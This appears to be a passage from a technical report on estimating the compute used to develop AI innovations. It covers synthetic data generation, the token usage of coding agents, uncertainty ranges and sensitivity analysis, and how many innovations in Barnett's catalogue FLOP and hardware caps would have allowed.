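When a paper reports the amount of synthetic data, the estimator can multiply the number of tokens by 2 FLOP per active parameter of the model that generated them. Generating 10 billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, takes 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a 7-billion-parameter model once on those tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Leaving attention aside, generating the data takes more compute than training on it once whenever the generating model has more than three times as many active parameters as the trained model. If the developers keep only one answer in four, generation takes four times as much compute.

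The available figure for Olmo 3 is 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD's MI250X chips, used to generate synthetic data and filter prompts. The rest of the project took 8.34 million H100-hours. Morrison, Smith and Strubell warn that the two kinds of hour aren't comparable, although they add them together in their summary table to get 13.2 million.

Each MI250X consists of two processors, which software treats as separate GPUs. The reported emissions match a power draw of 200 watts over the 4.9 million hours. That is the power of one processor, so the hours must be per processor. AMD rates the whole chip at 383 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so one processor has about a fifth of the peak throughput of an H100. At that ratio, the data generation took the equivalent of 0.94 million H100-hours, which adds 11% to the project. Counting the raw hours as H100-hours would give 58%. At 1–10% utilisation, the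 data generation used between 3 × 10²² and 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3–29% of the compute used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model.

### The compute that research agents use

A project's GPU-hours usually leave out its coding agents, because the agents' models run on a provider's chips. Sometimes the only clue to the agents' compute is what the researchers' usage would cost. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

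| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use per researcher per day | $2,400 | Stated, at list prices |
| Average price per million tokens processed | $10 | Guessed |
| Tokens processed per day | 240 million | Derived |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | Guessed |
| Attention over the context | None | Left out for simplicity |

240 × 10⁶ × 2 × 100 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day

That is slightly more than the 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the reported experiments in the Transformer paper.

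At each step, an agent resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026*, based on traffic through a service that connects customers to many models, reports that input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October. Providers keep much of this input in a cache and charge less for it. Compared with cached input on OpenRouter, new input costs nearly 8 times as much and output costs 28 times as much.

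Cached tokens need no new multiplications by the model's parameters, so the token count should exclude them. This example assumes that new input costs $5 per million tokens, that the other prices follow OpenRouter's proportions, and that 1% of tokens are output. The cached shares are also assumptions.

| Cached share of all tokens | Tokens bought for $2,400 | Tokens processed | FLOP | FLOP if cached tokens are wrongly included |
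|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 billion | 470 million | 9.4 × 10¹⁹ | 9.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 90% | 2.0 billion | 200 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 97% | 2.7 billion | 82 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10²⁰ |

More caching means more tokens for the money but fewer operations, so the $10 price in the first calculation is reasonable only as a price per token processed. OpenRouter's average price for agents in early November was $0.12 per million tokens, but that includes cached tokens and many cheap open-weight models. Using that average here would make the estimate more than 80 times too high.

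New tokens still attend to the cached ones. The average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens. A context of that length would more than double the arithmetic per token for a 100-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, a width of 10,000 and full attention, raising the middle row to about 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Many recent models limit attention in some layers, so the real increase may be smaller.

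OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models. At a fixed price per token, 30 billion active parameters would give 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day and 300 billion would give 1.4 × 10²⁰. But larger models usually cost more per token, so an estimator should vary size and price together. If the price rose in proportion to size, the FLOP per dollar wouldn't change.

The first calculation gives 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. An H100 rented for training at $2 an hour and running at 25% utilisation gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, so converting agent spending at that rate would overstate the operations 22-fold. The low utilisation of text generation explains part of the gap, and the provider's profit and other costs probably explain another part. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that list prices don't reveal what OpenAI pays to run the models.

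### From one researcher to a project

Multiplying median usage by the number of researchers would understate a team's total, because a few people use far more than the rest. In mid-August, median usage at OpenAI was above $600 a day and the 90th percentile was above $7,000, according to OpenAI's September report. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, the mean would be about $3,800 a day, more than six times the median. That ratio depends heavily on the few highest users, so a team's total bill is much better evidence where available.

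Usage has also grown too fast for one month's figure to represent a whole project. The median quadrupled between mid-August and October, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Epoch AI). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If usage doubles every month, a six-month project's total usage is only about twice that of its last month, so multiplying the last month by six would make the total about three times too high.

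Mink cites an OpenAI estimate that monitoring agents' activity adds roughly 20% to the compute the activity uses, though the percentage varies by workload.

How much agents add to the total depends on the size of the project. Ten researchers at the October median would use about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP in 60 working days, or 44% of Barnett's total for fill-in-the-middle. For a method that needs only small experiments, the agents could easily use more compute than the experiments. In a large company, agents add little to the total. A thousand researchers at six times the October median would use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 250 working days, or 2% of the estimate for OpenAI's R&D in 2025.

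The total-to-reported ratio comes from the GPU-hours of experiments, so it should not be applied to the agents' compute. It is better to first estimate the compute used by the experiments, including the unreported ones, and then add the agents' compute on a separate line.

### What agents' logs make measurable

When agents run the experiments, software can record every attempt, including failures. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents three existing training programs to improve. During the search, the agents chose each change, edited the code and submitted it as a trial, and separate software measured the result, all without human intervention.

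| Task | Trials | Improvements kept | Trials per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: train a very small language model in 10 minutes | 900 | 36 | 25 |
| NanoChat-D12: pretrain a language model on a fixed budget | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier as fast as possible | 97 | 4 | 24 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 592 ran correctly but brought no improvement. Another 560 failed, for example because the program crashed, ran over its time limit or missed the required accuracy.

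Labs don't publish this failure rate for their own ideas. Each log entry also includes timing, so an estimator could calculate how much compute the failures used instead of assuming a percentage.

Even without individual timings, the trial budget and completion rate limit the compute to a fairly narrow range. Each Parameter Golf trial had a budget of 10 minutes on eight H100s, or 1.33 GPU-hours, so 900 full-length trials take 1,200 GPU-hours. A single agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 27 minutes, because evaluation, queueing and logging also took time. If each trial had occupied all eight chips for the full 27 minutes, the total would be 3,200 GPU-hours. At 35% utilisation, these two totals correspond to 1.5 × 10²¹ and 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

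Ning and colleagues also ran 600 control trials, which help separate compute used from compute required. In the first 200 trials of the main Parameter Golf search, agents that could read the record of earlier attempts found 16 improvements. Agents without that record found three in 200 trials. The exact ratio is uncertain because there was only one search of each kind, but the compute per improvement clearly depends on how well the researchers, human or AI, learn from failures.

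These rates may not apply to more original research, because the agents combined known techniques. Ning and colleagues say none of the proposals was as structurally new as the Transformer. The totals leave out two earlier series of 91 trials each, which would add 10% to the number of trials.

A full count would also include the compute used to process the agents' own tokens. At 35% utilisation, a full-length Parameter Golf trial takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An agent with 100 billion active parameters would use about as much to process 8 million tokens, not counting attention. Such estimates would be much easier if published trial logs included the model and the number of new input tokens and output tokens for each trial.

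## Putting a range on the total and finding which assumption drives it

The range for the total has to combine the uncertainty in every part of the estimate. For the Transformer, the two main parts are the compute for the reported experiments and the ratio of total to reported compute. Working out how much each adds to the range shows where more research would narrow it most.

### Why ranges should be factors

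A development compute estimate is mostly a product of several values, so it makes sense to state its uncertainty as a factor. If the token count is double the true value, the total is also doubled, whatever the other values are. "4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP within a factor of 2" means between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Percentages work badly for uncertainties this large. The UN's climate panel publishes rules for combining uncertainties in greenhouse gas inventories, which are sums of products, as compute estimates are. The simple rule for products in IPCC (2019) is to square the percentage uncertainties, add the squares and take the square root. This is reasonably accurate for uncertainties up to about 30%. For lopsided ranges, the guidelines recommend using the larger side, so a factor of 2 becomes 100% and a factor of 3.5 becomes 250%. Combining those two gives 269%, which makes the low end of the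 range a negative number of operations.

Logarithms avoid this problem. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so errors that multiply in the estimate add in its logarithm. On a log scale, half the estimate and double the estimate are equally far from it. The conversion is exact, according to the standard guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008).

The guide also warns against widening a range to cover an error that has a known direction. Leaving out unreported experiments always makes a total too low, so the estimator should multiply the total by a ratio to correct for this rather than quote 4 × 10¹⁹ with a very wide range.

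### The log-normal distribution

To show which values in a range are more likely, the estimator needs a probability distribution. The most familiar is the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which values near the centre are the most likely and the probability falls equally on both sides. The standard deviation measures its width, and 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre.

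A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. It is always positive, and it is as likely to be more than three times its median as less than a third of it. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce this distribution, just as adding many independent amounts tends to produce a bell curve.

If a 90% range extends by the same factor above and below the median, the matching log-normal distribution has a standard deviation, in natural-log units, equal to the natural logarithm of that factor divided by 1.645. A factor of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.42 (0.693 ÷ 1.645).

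This conversion only works if the range covers 90%. Denain and Wu set their 15–35% utilisation range at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it covers 80%. The equivalent 90% range is about 13–39%. The difference is larger for wider ranges. Epoch AI gives 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP as the 80% range for OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo, which is a factor of 10 either way. The equivalent 90% range would span a factor of 19 either way.

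### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Estimators who have no better basis for a range can start from the grades in Epoch AI's database.

| Grade | 90% interval | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | The developers report the value or everything needed to calculate it, or the only gap is a narrow one | A language model with known chips and hours but no utilisation figure |
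| Likely | Factor of 10 | A further detail is ambiguous | MedBERT, with its missing number format |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | The estimate depends almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details | GPT-4, for which Epoch AI used second-hand reports of the hardware and training time |

Each entry has one grade for compute, parameters and data together, set by the most uncertain of the three. A model with a well-documented compute figure can therefore have a low grade because nobody knows how much data it used.

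The grades apply to the training of one model and do not account for unreported experiments, so a paper's reported compute can easily be graded "confident" when its development compute is only "likely".

### The Transformer estimate, step by step

The inputs are:

- **Reported experiments:** 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, within a factor of 2. Counting operations gives 3.9 × 10¹⁹. The hardware method gives 1.1 × 10²⁰, but it assumes an unrealistically high speed. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of 2.
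- **Total-to-reported ratio:** 7, within a factor of 3.5, or from 2 to 24.5. The central value is the one suggested earlier for an unfamiliar kind of system, with Moshi as the closest record.

Both ranges are 90% intervals, and the calculation treats their errors as independent.

1. Multiply the central values: 4 × 10¹⁹ × 7 = 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each factor: ln 2 = 0.693 and ln 3.5 = 1.253.
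3. Square them and add: 0.480 + 1.569 = 2.050 (the last digit differs because of rounding).
4. Take the square root, 1.432, and turn it back into a factor: e^1.432 ≈ 4.2.
5. Divide and multiply the central value by 4.2. This gives a 90% interval from about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.
6. Divide each square by their sum. The ratio supplies 1.569 ÷ 2.050 = 77% of the variance, and the reported experiments supply 23%.

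Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Dividing by 1.645 is unnecessary here because all the ranges are 90% intervals, so the divisor cancels.

A common shortcut is to multiply the two lowest values together and then the two highest. That gives 4 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²¹, a factor of 7 either way. This range covers about 97% of the probability, which is too wide for a 90% interval, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be at their low ends or both at their high ends.

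The central ratio of 7 may be too high. The Transformer was a new design, but the team worked at an established lab and could build on years of translation research. Using the ratio suggested for a typical methods paper (3, with an interval from 1.3 to 15) lowers the central estimate to 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and gives an interval from about 4 × 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²⁰. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the choice of ratio matters less than you might expect from the gap between 3 and 7.

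Neither interval covers disagreements about scope, such as whether to include earlier research on attention. That is a decision about what to measure, so it calls for a separate estimate.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The six steps give an exact answer only when every input is log-normal and the estimate is a pure product. Many estimates also contain sums, for example when the compute used by research agents is on a separate line. For these, the usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. Three rounds for the Transformer might look like this:

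| Reported experiments (FLOP) | Ratio | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | 4.2 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 11.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

After 10,000 rounds, the estimator sorts the totals. The 500th and the 9,500th mark the ends of the 90% interval.

The method can handle distributions of any shape and inputs whose errors are related, as the GHG Institute explains in its training material on emissions inventories. It can also keep inputs within hard limits. About 0.5% of draws from the log-normal distribution for the ratio would be below 1, an impossible value. The estimator can avoid this by drawing the amount of unreported compute per unit of reported compute and adding 1.

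When uncertainties are modest, simulation gives nearly the same result as the simple rules. In an IPCC guidelines example on methane from dairy cow manure, the simple rules give an uncertainty of 35%, and two simulations give 36% and 37%.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) applies Monte Carlo simulation to the cost of training. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for hardware and energy costs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. In one of the few available checks, the cost inferred from the training log of Meta's OPT-175B is $1.98 million, which is 2.8 times the central estimate of $700,000 but within the interval.

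However, running more simulations will not reveal or correct a badly chosen input. The same paper gives the total-to-final ratio a 90% interval from 1.2 to 4, based on a handful of cases such as BLOOM and OPT. The later GPU-hour ratios for Olmo 3 (5.6) and Moshi (above 25) both fall outside that interval. When only a few past cases are available, the range should be clearly wider than the spread of those cases.

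### Independent and shared errors

The range on the total depends on whether the errors in the individual estimates are related. Suppose that the estimate for each of the 22 runs in the Transformer paper is right within a factor of 2 and that the errors are independent. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the sum is right within a factor of about 1.3. The factor would be about 1.2 if the runs were equal in size, but two large runs make up nearly half the total, so less of the error cancels.

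If the assumed batch size is wrong, the errors don't cancel across runs, because every run used the same batch size. If it is off by a factor of 2, the total is off by a factor of 2, however many runs there are. An error in utilisation has the same effect in the hardware method, and so does an error in the total-to-reported ratio.

JCGM gives an example of errors that share a source, in which a technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard. If the standard is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, the total resistance of the ten connected in series is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohms, about a third of the correct value.

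The guide's remedy is to make the common cause a separate input. In each round, a simulation draws one value for batch size or utilisation and applies it to all the runs, as Denain and Wu did with utilisation and price.

For the Transformer, this means splitting the factor of 2 for the reported experiments into two parts. Independent errors in the single runs account for a factor of 1.3, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for shared errors (the two combine to 2 by the same squaring and adding as before). These two factors replace the original factor of 2, because keeping it as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

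The errors in the two main inputs can also be correlated. For example, it may be unclear whether a briefly mentioned experiment counts as reported. Including it raises the reported compute but lowers the ratio, so the errors partly cancel. A correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs would narrow the Transformer's interval from a factor of 4.2 to a factor of 3, while +0.5 would widen it to a factor of 5.5.

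### Finding the assumption that matters most

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The table shows the results for the Transformer, along with each input's share of the variance.

| Input | 90% range | Total at the low end (FLOP) | Total at the high end (FLOP) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors in single runs | Factor of 1.3 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 3% |
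| Errors shared by all runs | Factor of 1.9 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 20% |
| Total-to-reported ratio | Factor of 3.5 | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 77% |

This kind of table is useful only if the estimator varies each input across its own realistic range. If the estimator instead raised each input by 10%, one at a time, the total would rise by 10% each time, and all three inputs would seem equally important.

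*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* describes changing one input at a time as the most popular approach in the literature, despite its known weaknesses. One weakness is that it never changes several inputs together. With two inputs, the possible combinations form a square, and the method explores only a cross through its centre. The circle around that cross fills only 79% of the square, and the equivalent ball fills a smaller share of the space as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, the method leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored, according to Saltelli (2016).

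This matters little for a pure product, because each input has the same proportional effect whatever the others are. The table ranks the three inputs correctly, although its highest total is below the top of the 90% interval. The ranking can fail when the effect of one input depends on another. In the earlier example of abandoned ideas, the number of failures multiplies the compute of each:

| | Each failure uses 5% of the successful project's compute | Each failure uses 30% |
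|---|---|---|
| No failed ideas | 1 | 1 |
| Nine failed ideas | 1.45 | 3.7 |

The values are multiples of the successful project's own compute. With a baseline of no failures and 5% compute per failure, changing the compute per failure has no effect on the total, and changing the number of failures raises it by 45%. An estimator who changed one input at a time would conclude that the compute per failure is irrelevant and would miss the value of 3.7 that comes from changing both.

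Variance shares solve this problem because they use all the combinations. To find one input's share, the estimator fixes that input at each of its values in turn and averages the total over all the values of the other inputs. The variance of these averages, divided by the variance of all the totals, is the share that the input explains by itself. If the four outcomes above are equally likely, the number of failures explains about half the variance, the compute per failure explains about a quarter, and their interaction explains the remaining quarter.

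The shares also show which fact is most worth finding out. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online guide, calls this use factor prioritisation. Finding the Transformer's exact reported compute would narrow the interval only from a factor of 4.2 to a factor of 3.5, while finding the exact ratio would narrow it to a factor of 2. Emailing the researchers about their unpublished runs could therefore narrow the interval more than spending days recounting the published ones.

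If a paper were poorly documented and its reported compute were only "likely" (within a factor of 10), that figure would account for 77% of the variance, and the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 14. Recounting the runs would then be the better use of time.

The ranges can be fairly rough, though this works better for estimates with many parameters than for those with one dominant input. The European Environment Agency's *Uncertainties*, a guidance chapter on emissions inventories, suggests that values such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 are probably precise enough. In one exercise, changing a parameter's range threefold made no significant difference to the overall uncertainty. In the Transformer estimate, where the ratio is the dominant input, rounding its factor from 3.5 up to 5 would widen the interval from a factor of 4.2 to a factor of 5.8.

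### Which number to report

JCGM recommends giving an uncertainty to at most two significant digits and rounding the estimate to match. For the Transformer, "about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.2 × 10²¹" is precise enough. Barnett gives most totals to three digits, such as 6.22 × 10²⁰ for FlashAttention, although the earlier recount came to 3.4 times that figure.

Extra digits are still useful in intermediate calculations. The odd decimals in Barnett's capacity figure for FlashAttention made it possible to work out which chips he had counted. It is best to publish the unrounded inputs in a worksheet and round only the result.

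The form of the result should depend on the question:

- **A lower bound** is enough to show that a project used more than some amount. The reported experiments provide one without any assumption about the ratio. Because 4 × 10¹⁹ could itself be too high, a cautious bound for the Transformer is the bottom of its range, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
- **A point estimate** is convenient for comparing projects of very different sizes. The median, 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is as likely to be too high as too low. For adding projects together, the mean is better. The mean of a log-normal distribution is higher than its median, because the high values are much further away than the low ones. Here it is 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
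- **An interval**, or the distribution behind it, is best for a comparison with a limit. The Transformer's distribution gives a 93% probability that development took less than 10²¹ FLOP, but only a 12% probability that it took less than 10²⁰.

### Updating the estimate

Suppose one of the Transformer's developers checked old records and recalled that the whole project took about 50,000 P100-hours (an invented figure). The reported runs took about 3,260 GPU-hours, so the ratio of total to reported GPU-hours would be 15.3.

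An uncertainty of a factor of 2 either way seems reasonable for this figure, because it is partly from memory and rough trial runs may have done less arithmetic per hour than the published ones. The earlier ratio of 7, within a factor of 3.5, still deserves some weight because it came from other projects and is therefore independent evidence.

To combine the two, the estimator averages their logarithms and weights each by 1 ÷ (ln factor)². The weights are 0.64 for the old ratio and 2.08 for the new one:

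(0.64 × ln 7 + 2.08 × ln 15.3) ÷ (0.64 + 2.08) ≈ 2.54

This corresponds to a ratio of about 12.7. The weights sum to 2.72, so the factor for the ratio's range is e^(1/√2.72) ≈ e^0.61 ≈ 1.8. Repeating the six steps with the new ratio gives the updated estimate.

| | Before the reply | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 7, within a factor of 3.5 | 12.7, within a factor of 1.8 |
| Central total (FLOP) | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |
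| 90% interval (FLOP) | 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Ratio's share of variance | 77% | 43% |

The reply nearly triples the lower end of the interval but barely changes the upper end. The reported experiments now account for more than half of the variance, so the next thing to check is the batch size.

Using the reply to update the ratio is safer than converting the 50,000 hours into FLOP and averaging the result with the old total. The conversion needs a speed per chip, which would naturally be inferred from the operation count for the reported runs. Any mistake in that count would then affect both totals, and averaging them as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow.

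Some facts only set a limit on the total. If company records showed that the team could not have used more than 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the estimator would discard every simulated total above that and recalculate the percentiles from the rest.

Other people can make these updates only if the estimator publishes each input, its range and the reason for it. JCGM suggests testing any measurement the same way, by asking whether a reader could revise the result when new data arrive.

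## Applying the estimates to many innovations: trends, compute caps and how far the results move

A policymaker considering a compute cap needs to know how many innovations it would have stopped, and how quickly that number is changing. Barnett was the first to address both questions with data, using a catalogue of 36 innovations that he presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2025. Several of his entries are off by a factor of two or more, and nearly all leave out unreported experiments, so we should check which of his conclusions still hold.

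### How Barnett built the catalogue

Barnett started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models at release and their developers described the training in detail. Both built on earlier versions, so he also read the reports on LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. An innovation qualified if the developers used it in pretraining or cited it as the inspiration for something they used. He did not consider citation counts.

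The resulting list consists of methods that have been shown to work. Nine are ways of scaling up training, mostly by dividing it among many chips, and eight change the model's architecture. Seven make each training step more efficient, and six change the training process. Four concern data, and two are scaling laws. The oldest dates from 2014 and the newest from December 2024.

Choosing innovations this way leaves out closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These laboratories often work at the largest scales, and their internal methods may need different amounts of compute. The approach also favours the developers' own work, since companies tend to cite themselves; five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. He excluded post-training, which at the time generally used much less compute than pretraining. He warned that this might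 change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, which they have since done.

### How fast the compute per innovation is growing

Barnett fitted a trend line to the 27 innovations with a FLOP figure, leaving out the nine he marked as negligible. The compute behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Cheaper chips account for only a small part of this growth, because throughput per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year. Dividing 2.53 by 1.3 suggests that spending per innovation nearly doubled each year.

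The recalculations from here on are this report's own, using Barnett's published table. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms closely reproduces his trends, giving 2.55 for FLOP and 2.13 for capacity. The next table shows how the FLOP trend changes with different choices.

| Change to the data or assumptions | Growth in FLOP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.55 |
| Leave out byte-pair encoding (2015), the earliest entry with a FLOP figure | 2.55 |
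| Leave out DeepSeek's two validation entries | 2.46 |
| Leave out the five mathematically equivalent methods that have a FLOP figure | 3.0 |
| Multiply every entry by the same total-to-reported ratio | 2.55 |
| Let the ratio rise from 3 to 10 over seven years | 3.0 |

A constant ratio of total to reported compute does not change the trend's slope, because it raises every point on the logarithmic scale by the same distance. A ratio that rises from 3 to 10 over seven years multiplies each year's growth factor by (10/3)^(1/7), or about 1.19. Nobody knows whether the ratio has risen. The development share of GPU-hours doubled between OLMo and Olmo 3, but that comparison uses final runs, and the records of total-to-reported ratios are all too recent to show a trend.

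Including mathematically equivalent methods lowers the estimated growth rate because their developers could test them with almost any amount of compute. Without them, growth is about 3.0-fold a year, which is still within Barnett's interval and is probably the better figure for innovations that require real training runs.

The capacity trend is much less robust. Removing two early entries, a 2014 technique for programming GPUs and byte-pair encoding, lowers the estimated growth from 2.13-fold to 1.68-fold a year. All eight innovations from 2024 lack a capacity figure, so the data end in November 2023. If the developers of those eight used large clusters, as seems likely, including their figures would raise the growth estimate.

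By comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. Over seven years at that rate, the experiments behind a typical innovation became about 120 times smaller relative to the largest training runs. For total development compute to have kept pace with those runs, the total-to-reported ratio would have had to rise by the same factor, which is hard to believe. So researchers have evidently developed useful methods with experiments that are shrinking relative to the models that eventually use them.

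### The projection for 2028

If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028, excluding those with negligible compute, to take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a hardware capacity of about 10⁶ TFLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

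This is a projection of a median, and individual innovations vary widely around it. Tensor parallelism took about 500 times as much compute to develop as RMSNorm, a small change to a model's architecture, though the two appeared a month apart in 2019. The median itself is also uncertain. Extending the line from the middle of the data, with the slopes at the two ends of Barnett's interval, gives a median between 1.5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the start of 2028.

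Unreported experiments do not change the growth rate, but they mean that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would start to affect research sooner than the published trend implies. If true totals are three times the reported ones, the median reaches that level about 14 months earlier, around the end of 2026.

### Innovations allowed under a FLOP cap

To study caps, Barnett counted the innovations whose compute was below a given limit. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

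GPT-2 took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 21 of the 36 innovations are at or below that amount. One of them, grouped-query attention, is almost exactly on the line at 1.91 × 10²¹. Multiplying every reported total by the same ratio reduces the count:

| True total ÷ reported total | Allowed, of all 36 | Allowed, of the 27 with a FLOP figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 (58%) | 12 (44%) |
| 3 | 17 (47%) | 8 (30%) |
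| 5 | 15 (42%) | 6 (22%) |
| 15 | 14 (39%) | 5 (19%) |
| 25 | 13 (36%) | 4 (15%) |

The first count falls slowly because the nine negligible innovations pass at any ratio. That is reasonable for a short test of a method that leaves the mathematics unchanged, but it means that changing the ratio cannot affect the result for a quarter of the catalogue. Among the remaining innovations, a ratio of 5 halves the number allowed.

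Each project actually has its own ratio. If we draw each ratio separately from the range suggested for a typical methods paper, with a centre of 3 and a 90% interval from 1.3 to 15, the cap allows about 16 innovations on average, and usually between 15 and 18. Barnett's "about half" holds up reasonably well after correcting for unreported experiments. A single mistake in the table changes the result even less. For example, the recount of FlashAttention at 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP would move it just over the cap and reduce the number of allowed innovations from 21 to 20.

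Grouping the innovations by date changes the picture far more:

| Published | Innovations | Allowed under the GPT-2 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The "about half" figure is an average over a decade in which the compute per innovation grew several thousandfold. The same cap would have blocked all eight innovations from the most recent year in the catalogue, even with no correction for unreported work. One of them, a DeepSeek method for spreading tokens evenly among a model's experts, exceeded the cap by less than 50%, while the other seven used at least 34 times the cap.

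The 2024 group is unusual, though. Five of its eight entries come from DeepSeek, including the two that only validate earlier methods, and none of the eight is a method that needs just a short test. Innovations from 2024 that took little compute may also have come too late for models released that year. The true share for 2024 was probably above zero, but a fixed cap clearly becomes stricter as research grows, and this is not visible in a count over the whole decade.

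The count also depends on the period the cap covers. Barnett says a FLOP cap could reset every month, yet he compares it with the total for a whole project. With 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP each month, a team could use 2.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, enough for the reported experiments behind 25 of the 36 innovations.

### Innovations allowed under a hardware cap

Eight H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 7,912 TFLOP/s. Barnett gives a capacity for 23 innovations, and 13 of these (57%) are below that peak. Breadth-first pipeline parallelism is just above it, at 8,000 TFLOP/s.

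The other 13 innovations have no capacity figure. If they all used less than eight H100s' worth of hardware, the cap would have allowed 26 of 36, or 72%. If they all used more, it would have allowed 36%. Leaving these 13 out means assuming that they are similar to the known cases, which they are not, since they include nine of the 11 innovations with the most FLOP.

Those FLOP totals can narrow the range. Eight H100s at 35% utilisation perform about 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP a month, so the nine large innovations would each have taken them between nine months (fill-in-the-middle) and four and a half years (multi-token prediction). The developers almost certainly used more hardware than eight H100s. If all nine innovations exceeded the cap, it would have allowed between 13 and 17 of the 36, or 36–47%. Barnett's table lists the capacity used for zero-bubble pipeline parallelism at half its true value,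 and correcting this lowers the range to 33–44%. "About half" is therefore probably too high for the hardware cap.

Nine of the ten innovations known to exceed the cap concern large-scale training, and most of these divide the work among many chips. A researcher limited to eight chips could not test such methods at scale, but would also have little use for them. Organisations permitted to run larger clusters would lose out if they had relied on outsiders to invent the methods.

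For most other innovations, a hardware cap would mainly slow the research, provided the models fit on the allowed chips. Eight H100s can perform as many operations in eight days as the GPT-2 cap allows in total, so the two caps are much less alike than their similar results suggest. In a year, the eight H100s could perform 8.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than the reported total for 29 of the 36 innovations.

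### What researchers could have done with less

All these counts compare a cap with the compute that developers used. What decides whether they could have made the discovery is the compute it required:

compute required = reported compute × total-to-reported ratio × share that was unavoidable

If the true totals were three times the reported ones but researchers could have managed with a third of the compute, the two corrections would cancel and the number of innovations under the GPT-2 cap would return to 21. If researchers could have managed with a tenth of the compute, the number would rise to 24. It would rise much further only if they could have managed with far less than a tenth, because the catalogue has a wide gap between 1.0 × 10²² and 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

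Barnett argues that a modest saving would not change his result much. His table supports this, since doubling the GPT-2 cap allows only two more innovations.

How much compute a team could save depends on the type of innovation. For tensor parallelism, a ten-minute test would have taken about one five-thousandth of the reported compute. The possible savings are smaller for fill-in-the-middle, because testing it required full training runs with and without the change. Its developers could have dropped the largest models, but a company planning an expensive run might then have found the result less convincing.

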